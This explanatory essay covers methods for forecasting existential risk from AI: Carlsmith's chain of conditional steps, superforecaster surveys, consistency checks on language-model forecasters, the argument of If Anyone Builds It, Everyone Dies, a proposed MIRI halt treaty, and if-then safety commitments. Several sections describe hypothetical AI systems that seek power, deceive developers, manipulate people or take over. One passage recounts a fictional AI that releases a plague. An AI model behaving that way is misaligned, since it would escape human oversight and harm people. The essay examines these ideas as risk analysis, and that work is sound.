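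A later survey built the rule into its form. Seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of four events and estimated the risk of extinction in each. The form displayed the overall risk that these answers implied. The group's average was 0.94%, far above the earlier 0.25%, and two people had roughly quadrupled their own estimates. News from the intervening months or the exercise itself may have caused the increase. Because the scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%, their total could not grow as it did when Tetlock's experts considered Canada, but forecasters could still overestimate the risk of extinction within a vivid scenario.

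McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask people for conditional forecasts or how accurate those forecasts are. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, cited in Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026), suggest that people's probability estimates in general contradict one another because people base them on a mental sample of possible cases.

Researchers can test language models on far more questions than eight people could answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability, including those for conditional probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ten checks, including the law of total probability. A model failed a check when its answers were at least as inconsistent as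 giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the law of total probability 47% of the time and a simpler rule, that P(X and H) equals P(X) × P(H|X), 41% of the time.

Models that violated the simpler rule more severely also made less accurate forecasts, with a correlation of about 0.9 on the website questions. For the law of total probability, the correlation was 0.20 or 0.77 depending on the measure of inconsistency, and near zero on questions drawn from news articles. Paleka and colleagues also wrote a program that adjusts a model's answers to satisfy a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts followed that rule more closely, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the checks.

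Asking related questions together may be a better remedy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future share prices and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the answers. One model gave a share's return a 40% chance of landing in one range, a 38% chance of landing in the next, and an 82% chance of landing in either. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. In further tests, the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less consistent when questions linked several days or two shares, which is discouraging for trees that link events decades apart. Averaging its repeated answers helped only a little, because it usually gave the same answer each time. But asking it about all 14 next-day events in a single query almost eliminated the inconsistency.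 The form with 16 scenarios applies the same idea to people.

The best recent models are much more consistent, at least on questions that supply the evidence. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and compared their direct answers with the totals implied by their conditional answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Several other models remained inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. Larger gaps went with larger errors, so a gap is a useful sign of error. But replacing the direct answer with the implied total doesn't fix the problem, because the total was closer to the truth in fewer than half of cases for every model.

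Two models also confused P(H|X) with P(H|do X) on one question. Technicians had charged some batteries quickly and others slowly, using slow charging mostly for batteries from one production line. Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly regardless of which line it came from. The correct answer was 60.5%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging.

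### Whether people update as they said they would

Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and people may not change their minds in the way they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030. One of the 75 questions is due earlier, in 2026. It resolves as yes if at least two of three things happen: AI alone writes three review articles in reasonably prominent journals, AI alone writes three apps in commercial use, or over 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say they could not do their current work without AI. This question would be a weak test because it did not make the shortlist and the superforecasters had only about a minute to consider it.

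A shortlisted question about deceptive AI could resolve before its 2030 deadline. The superforecasters gave a 32% chance of a yes, and on average thought extinction would be 3.2 times as likely if that happened. The study's one-line summary describes a costly incident, after which developers or experts conclude that the AI behaved deceptively. Under the full rules, though, a leading company only has to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems was deceptive, so a safety test result might count. A forecaster who had pictured a costly incident would have good reason to update much less after a test result, which could look like a failure to update as promised in a follow-up survey.

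## Carlsmith's chain of conditional steps to a single probability

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) builds an overall probability out of conditional ones, whereas participants in the conditional-tree study gave an overall probability of extinction and then said which events would change it. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which humans permanently lose power to AI systems they can't control. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go, so people might survive it.

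### From six steps to 5%

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). The table lists his probability for each step, given all the earlier steps, and the running product of these probabilities.

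| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
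| This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% in the top row is the probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The other five estimates multiply to 7.9%, the probability of catastrophe conditional on that feasibility. A reader who accepts those five but puts the first at 95% would get a total probability of 7.5%.

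Carlsmith encourages readers to substitute their own figures in this way, but the result is only approximate because the 7.9% averages over early and late arrival dates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070. A reader who chose 95% because they expect APS systems soon may therefore also need to raise their estimates for the later steps.

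The chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith therefore calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He describes the estimate as unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and trying low and high figures for every step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't revise the six figures in the note announcing this, so readers can't tell which step he had become more worried about.

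### What the reviewers disagreed about

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, and half of their totals were at or below 2%. The lowest total was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest was more than 77%, from Soares. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the six steps. The table compares the superforecasters' median estimates with Carlsmith's and with those of three reviewers (Thorstad, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo).

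| | APS feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion of damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

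The superforecasters gave a lower total than Carlsmith (1% against 5%) because they mostly expected people to prevent or contain the damage, not because they expected slower progress in AI. They gave a 42% chance that the world would reach the point where dangerous APS systems are tempting to deploy and safe ones are much harder to build, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their estimates for the rest of the chain multiply to 0.5%, and his to 25%. For a government choosing between research on safer AI and plans for stopping AI systems that misbehave, this breakdown is more informative than either total, although none of the estimates shows how much a given policy would help.

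Carlsmith didn't move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their record when the questions were decades away. He also saw the last step as largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill counts for less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers suspected that splitting the forecast into steps had lowered the final probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six hurdles and given Trump a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

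Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't update enough on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with each of six steps 90% likely, or safe, with each step 30% likely. Taken alone, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 4.7%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the second step becomes 75% likely, and if that happens too, the third becomes 84% likely. The correct total is the average of the two worlds' totals, 53.1% and 0.07%, which is 26.6%, almost six times the figure reached without updating.

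He also argued that people leave out other routes to the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can give a six-step argument at most 26% and a ten-step argument at most 11%, however strong the evidence, so a sceptic can lower the estimate by adding steps.

Soares used a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. His estimates of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%, and he thought this was somewhat too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But the length of the chain explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Carlsmith's estimates for the same three steps were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to slightly under 5%, almost the same as his six-step total. Carlsmith admits that this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

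Carlsmith accepts that long chains can cause these errors, but replies that a short chain, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong. In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he wrote that he didn't think the solution was to stop breaking claims into parts. Some outcomes do need many conditions. The bias can also overstate risk. A pessimist could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that disaster is 74% likely. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, and Kaufman wanted to see more examples of how such estimates had turned out before anyone called the method a fallacy.

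Three sets of forecasts give some evidence of the size of the effect. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate steps like Carlsmith's and to estimate the total directly. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, much less than in the invented example, but people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may try to make their answers agree. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, a third below the 65% he stated. The superforecasters' medians multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of their stated 1%, but the use of medians could explain this gap, as it could in the epidemic survey.

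### Why 1.6% is the wrong average

Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, was much lower than any of these averages. It is conditional on someone building AGI, so the comparable figure from Carlsmith is 7.9% rather than 5.1%, though Bates set no 2070 deadline.

To reach it, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates then took the geometric mean of their odds by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability.

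The example with two worlds shows why the geometric mean of odds should not be used as the overall risk. For 53.1% and 0.07%, it gives 2.8%, while the arithmetic mean is 26.6%. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if all six steps happen. Of 2,000 such tickets, about 1,000 would be for dangerous worlds and about 1,000 for safe ones. About 531 of the first group and one of the second would pay out, for an average of $26.60 per ticket. A bettor who trusted the geometric mean would sell the ticket for $5 and lose $21.60 on average. The arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability, which weights each world by how likely it is.

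The choice of average can reverse a decision. The 2-unit safeguard from the earlier example is worth buying when the risk is above 4%, and only the arithmetic mean is above that threshold.

Bates took the idea of using random draws from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. They asked how likely it is that there are none nearby. They couldn't answer this from the average number of civilisations, because a few crowded possible universes can raise the average even if most are empty. A catastrophe, by contrast, either happens or doesn't, so a bettor needs only its average probability over the possible worlds.

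In a later discussion, Bates put the arithmetic mean of the simulated totals at about 9.6%. Even this is probably too low, because mixing different people's answers ignores correlations within each person's answers. Someone who thinks alignment will be hard may also expect attempts to contain AI to fail. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, although missing answers may explain some of the difference.

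The geometric mean is better suited to pooling several people's opinions on the same question. It did better than the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons of forecasts. The arithmetic mean is also only as reliable as its weights. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers average about 17%, but three of them account for 85% of that, and nobody chose the twelve so that each would deserve equal weight.

Bates was right that the spread matters as well as the average. In the example, a government that could find out which world it was in would not buy the safeguard in the safe world, where it is useless. That information would be worth almost 1 unit, half the price of the safeguard.

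### The case against using any such number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both averages as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously between forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th-percentile estimate.

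Breaking the risk into steps doesn't remove this problem, since most of Carlsmith's steps also lack similar cases or a theory to base an estimate on. He says the steps are too imprecise for a prediction market and that readers should treat the numbers as very tentative.

A good record on other questions may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, with scores based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the first scoring better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. So a tournament could identify people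 who exaggerate small risks, but it would test them on other rare events, and their skill might not carry over to AI.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. This is a reasonable concern about surveys like Bates's. A weaker argument is that scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report the top of it. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who is unsure which of the two worlds is real does best by reporting the arithmetic mean, 26.6%. The arithmetic mean is much closer than the geometric mean to the figure for the dangerous world, but reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

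Their objection is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens particular people and companies, and in their view it owes those affected an explanation that doesn't depend on someone's hunch. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that we keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

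His example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if the visible faces are typical of the rest, but 5/12 if each hidden face is given an even chance of having a star. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much of the answer comes from ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

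Lohn divides an expert's confidence about AI risk into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 claims to know everything relevant, while one with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 claims to know almost nothing, yet the probability is 25% for both. Plausibility is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker might reasonably fund research after hearing from the second expert but not the first.

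Lohn acknowledges that the method has its own problems. Experts have had less practice estimating belief than probability, and there are several rules for combining their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule.

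Belief and plausibility also don't settle what to do. A ticket that pays $6 if the die shows a star is worth $1 according to belief and $4 according to plausibility. Buying it for $3 makes sense as a bet only if the chance of a star is above one half, and the range includes chances both above and below that. For the expert who claims to know almost nothing, the range is so wide that nearly every decision stays open. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, so the method wouldn't necessarily reassure people who think current estimates are inflated.

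### How far a decision commits someone to a probability

The usual reply to these objections is that people who refuse to give a number still act on one, as legislators do when they vote on the safeguard. Carlsmith makes this point, saying that people's actions often express bets about the future. People who judge the risk too low to act on have no better reference class or theory than people who judge it high enough.

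This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as the neutral choice. But if the decision maker cares about more than expected losses, we can't infer even a rough range for the risk from the decision. A legislator might think the risk is 10% and still vote against a restriction because the state has no right to impose it on such disputed grounds. The need to choose also doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable.

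How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on what the safeguard costs. For a safeguard that costs 2 units, the threshold is 4%. Five of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave totals above that and seven gave totals below it, so they would split over whether to adopt it. If it cost 0.1 units, the threshold would be 0.2%, and ten of the twelve should support it, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of almost 200. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive measures, such as restrictions on open models, for which the decision depends on whose estimate the government believes.

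## The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Carlsmith assigned a probability to every step of his argument, starting with whether dangerous AI would be feasible by 2070. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decline to say when such AI will be feasible. The book's title is a conditional forecast, and they are nearly certain of it.

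The book's forecast has a narrower condition than its title suggests. It applies if someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The forecast would not apply if a later generation built it by very different methods, or with a much better understanding of how such systems work.

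### Why they expect everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI, which they describe as growing it rather than crafting it. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers improve, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave. They argue that training a system to succeed also makes it act as though it wants to succeed. They mean "want" in the sense that a chess program wants to win, because it keeps finding ways around whatever its opponent does.

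Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI goals that differ from those its trainers intended. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts their analogy with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. Once humans had enough control over the world, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win people's approval might find, once it had the power, that drugging them worked best.

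*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that few such goals would be best served by keeping humans alive, and that a superintelligence would take the resources it needed much as people clear the forests where orangutans live. It compares humans fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army. It doesn't say how the AI would win, but argues that we can still expect to lose, as someone can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing its moves in advance.

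The methods for controlling an AI that can kill everyone would also have to work the first time, whereas engineers can correct a weak system after it fails. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this problem to building space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch.

### What they say about timing

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". They consider it an easy call that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless governments prevent it, and a hard call when that will happen. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also note that forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049 as of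 2021, but in 2033 two years later.

MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives a rough guess about timing. MIRI's researchers write that they would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away.

They also commit themselves to a high P(X), though less openly. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. The condition there is the lack of a response, so the figure includes the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, then

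P(H | no response) = P(X | no response) × P(H | X, no response) > 90%

A product of two probabilities can't exceed either of them, so both must be above 90%.

The part of the condition about present methods is less certain. MIRI accepts that superintelligence may not come from anything like today's language models, and Yudkowsky guesses that it will take up to two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. It is hard to say whether an AI that needed two such innovations would still count as "remotely like" current ones, so the forecast comes close to failing the clairvoyance test. The date matters here too, because methods and understanding have more time to change if superintelligence is thirty years away.

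### Who can decide with the conditional alone

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty that MIRI's governance team has drafted. The United States and China would sign first. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. By 2025, about 30 models had already exceeded ten times that amount. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000, would have to move them into monitored facilities. As a last resort, members could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

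Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies that make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML produces. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud access could therefore enforce a halt even if some countries refused to join.

For states in such a coalition, the conditional forecast matters most because they largely control whether anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 100 units and a superintelligence that turned out well would be a gain of 50. Allowing superintelligence would then be worthwhile only if the risk of it causing extinction were below one third, however soon companies could build it.

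When to start the halt is a harder question, because the treaty would do harm from its first day even if nobody were close to building superintelligence. Suppose that a ten-year halt does 5 units of harm and reliably prevents superintelligence while it lasts. The table shows how likely superintelligence would have to be in those ten years, without the treaty, for the halt to break even. It counts the gains from a good outcome as lost and ignores anything researchers might learn during the halt, which would favour halting.

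| P(H given X) | Break-even P(X) if extinction costs 100 | Break-even P(X) if extinction costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 10% | never | 9% |
| 1% | never | never |

Readers who accept something like the authors' 90% hardly need a forecast of the date, because MIRI's vague guess is enough to exceed the 6% threshold. At lower risks, the answer depends much more on the timing and on how bad extinction would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty report, discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. At that risk, with the invented figures used here, they should halt only if they consider extinction far worse than 100 units.

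A reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. That is reasonable advice for a voter in a country that could enforce a halt, but a city planning a flood barrier needs more. Suppose the barrier costs 60 units and will be worth 100 in 2050 if anyone is alive to use it. If superintelligence would kill everyone with 90% probability, and nothing else threatens the city's survival, the barrier is worth building only if

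100 × (1 − 0.9 × P(X)) > 60

which means that the chance of superintelligence by 2050 must be below 44%. The city can do almost nothing to change that chance, so it has to forecast it.

A pension fund's investments matter only in futures where people survive, because it owes no pensions if everyone dies. In some of those futures, nobody has managed to build superintelligence. In others, superintelligence has gone well, or a treaty has wiped out much of the value of chip makers' shares. The fund needs a probability for each of these futures.

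A small state without a chip industry needs to estimate how much its signature would change P(X). If X carries a 90% risk of a loss of 100 units, and joining the treaty would lower P(X) by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit to the world would be 0.09 units. The state might reasonably assign its diplomats to other work. The Netherlands has far more influence than its size suggests because ASML is based there.

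### Whether the missing date weakens the case

In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter argued that timelines bear more directly on decisions than the probability of an AI takeover does. Another objected that people will build superintelligence with different techniques from today's, so a risk estimate conditional on present techniques may greatly overstate the danger.

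Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments will probably never get a reliable date, and that those who wait for one will wait too long. Delay could also make a halt harder to enforce. In the published version of the treaty proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

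This is a good reply to someone who demands a precise date, but a rough one is still necessary. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* mentions that Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001. Nobody knew the date then either. If governments had imposed a strict halt that year, people would have lived with its restrictions for a quarter of a century, and as far as anyone can tell, it would not yet have prevented a superintelligence. The case for a halt is stronger now largely because AI has advanced so far and companies are spending so much to advance it further, and both are evidence about P(X).

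### Critics of the conditional itself

Other critics doubt that everyone would die. Kraus's main reason for hope is that AI systems could help researchers work out how to align a superintelligence. The authors answer that an AI able to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to help and safe enough to use. Kraus also suggests that billions of other capable AI systems might obstruct a takeover. The authors reply that nobody would know how to keep those systems aligned either.

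Collier argues in *More Was Possible* that the book's near certainty depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI leaps from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn from each generation and will have more than one try. Collier complains that the book introduces fast takeoff in only two sentences and never defends it. Yudkowsky responded that the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. He has a point, since even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system capable of defeating humanity. But the smaller the step from the previous system, the more likely methods tested on that system are to still work, so gradual progress should lower the risk even if it doesn't remove it.

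The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours many smaller measures, including some that would slow AI development at the critical stage. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would end well. MacAskill answered that the book had not argued for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he knew of nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it.

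That last point is probably the most important for a government, which has to compare a halt with its other options. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody acts and 2% with a halt. If smaller measures would cut the risk to 5%, a halt removes 3 more percentage points. If they would cut it only to 18%, a halt removes 16 more. Two governments that agree P(H|X) is 20% could therefore still disagree about the treaty because they expect different results from the smaller measures.

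### Forecasts that change what they predict

Kraus also objects that the authors sometimes assume society will barely react to the danger. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus finds this seriously implausible for a world with AI that capable. But in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for a halt. This is some evidence for the authors' pessimism, although governments can also respond in less drastic ways.

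Forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Stefan Schubert calls this error "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. Schubert's examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

A forecast can itself prompt that work. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that a high forecast can turn out too high because it alarms people into reducing the risk, and a low one can turn out too low because it encourages complacency. The essay proposes forecasting the risk separately for each response that society might make. MIRI gives only one of these forecasts, for a world without an aggressive response. Yudkowsky wants the same kind of number, and he objects to people trading estimates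 of "p(doom)" partly because "you want action-conditional doom".

The book's own forecast can't defeat itself in this way. If it frightens governments into a successful halt, nobody builds superintelligence, and the claim about what would happen if someone did is untested rather than wrong.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that about ten percentage points of this came from AI. The estimate allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future. Ord compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and expects humanity to remove one, which implies a risk of about one in three without that response. Both totals cover all existential risks, not just AI.

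Ord's overall estimate of one in six equals the risk given a serious response only if he was certain that response would happen. If he thought it 80% likely, and the risk without it is 33.3%, the risk given the response would be 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 33.3% is one sixth.

A reader of the essay on self-defeating predictions replied that they are rarely paradoxical, because a forecaster can take the reaction into account. Let r be the published forecast and f(r) the actual risk once people have reacted to it. The forecaster needs a fixed point, a value of r at which f(r) = r. Suppose that

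f(r) = 40% − 0.6 × r

A forecast of 40% then reduces the risk to 16%, and a forecast of 10% leaves it at 34%. But a forecast of 25% produces a risk of 25%. If f is continuous, there is always a forecast that matches the resulting risk. At r = 0 the actual risk can't be below the forecast, and at r = 100% it can't be above it, so the two must be equal at some r from 0 to 100%.

Publishing 40%, though, would leave people at less risk than publishing the accurate forecast of 25%, which gives a worried forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Saying that the risk is 40% if nobody reacts would be true and alarming, but it might alarm people less than a plain 40% would, since they can assume that somebody else will act.

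A fixed point may not exist if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a government will impose a halt only if the forecast is above 30%, and the halt would cut the risk from 40% to 10%. Any forecast up to 30% then leads to a risk of 40%, and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 10%, so no single number can be right. A forecaster who doesn't know the government's threshold can still find a consistent forecast, which is about 31% if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. But that figure averages over what the government itself might do, so it is no use to a government deciding whether to impose the halt, which needs to know that the risk is 40% without a halt and 10% with one.

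## If-then safety commitments at AI companies

Governments that demand a date for dangerous AI may never get one, but few will restrict a technology over a danger that might be decades away. Several AI companies have tried to avoid the question of timing by making if-then commitments. A company promises to have safeguards Y in place if one of its AI models has capability X, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

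### A tripwire for weapons advice

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The model's advice would have to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

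A company with such a model could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It would also have to store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A company that couldn't do both shouldn't release or keep the model.

Karnofsky's 10% is a conditional probability, the chance of success if someone tries. One attempt every ten years would therefore lead to an average of one catastrophe a century, and ten attempts a year would lead to an average of one a year. Karnofsky assumes for the example that the benefits of the safeguards outweigh their drawbacks, but whether they do depends on how many people would try as well as on what the model can do.

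The ideal test would give novices the model, ask them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no AI, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can run a harmless version in a laboratory, as they did with 153 novices in 2025, but this is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play a future AI over a chat service, to find out which steps people need help with and to collect questions for quicker tests. Most tests that companies run are quick, such as questions about biology, and are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them would therefore be a poor adviser on weapons, but passing doesn't show that a model would be a good one.

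Tests can also underrate a model that would do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety margin, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. How much warning this gives depends on the pace of progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates a doubling of the pace of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. A sixfold margin would last about ten months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024, explaining that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

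### Agreement without a shared forecast

If-then commitments appeal mainly because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can all support them. People who expect the capability next year expect strong safeguards next year, while people who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Like the regulator who can watch for X and respond, neither group needs P(X).

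An if-then safety commitment works only if everyone can see when its triggering condition has been met, there is enough time to install the safeguards, and the company keeps its word.

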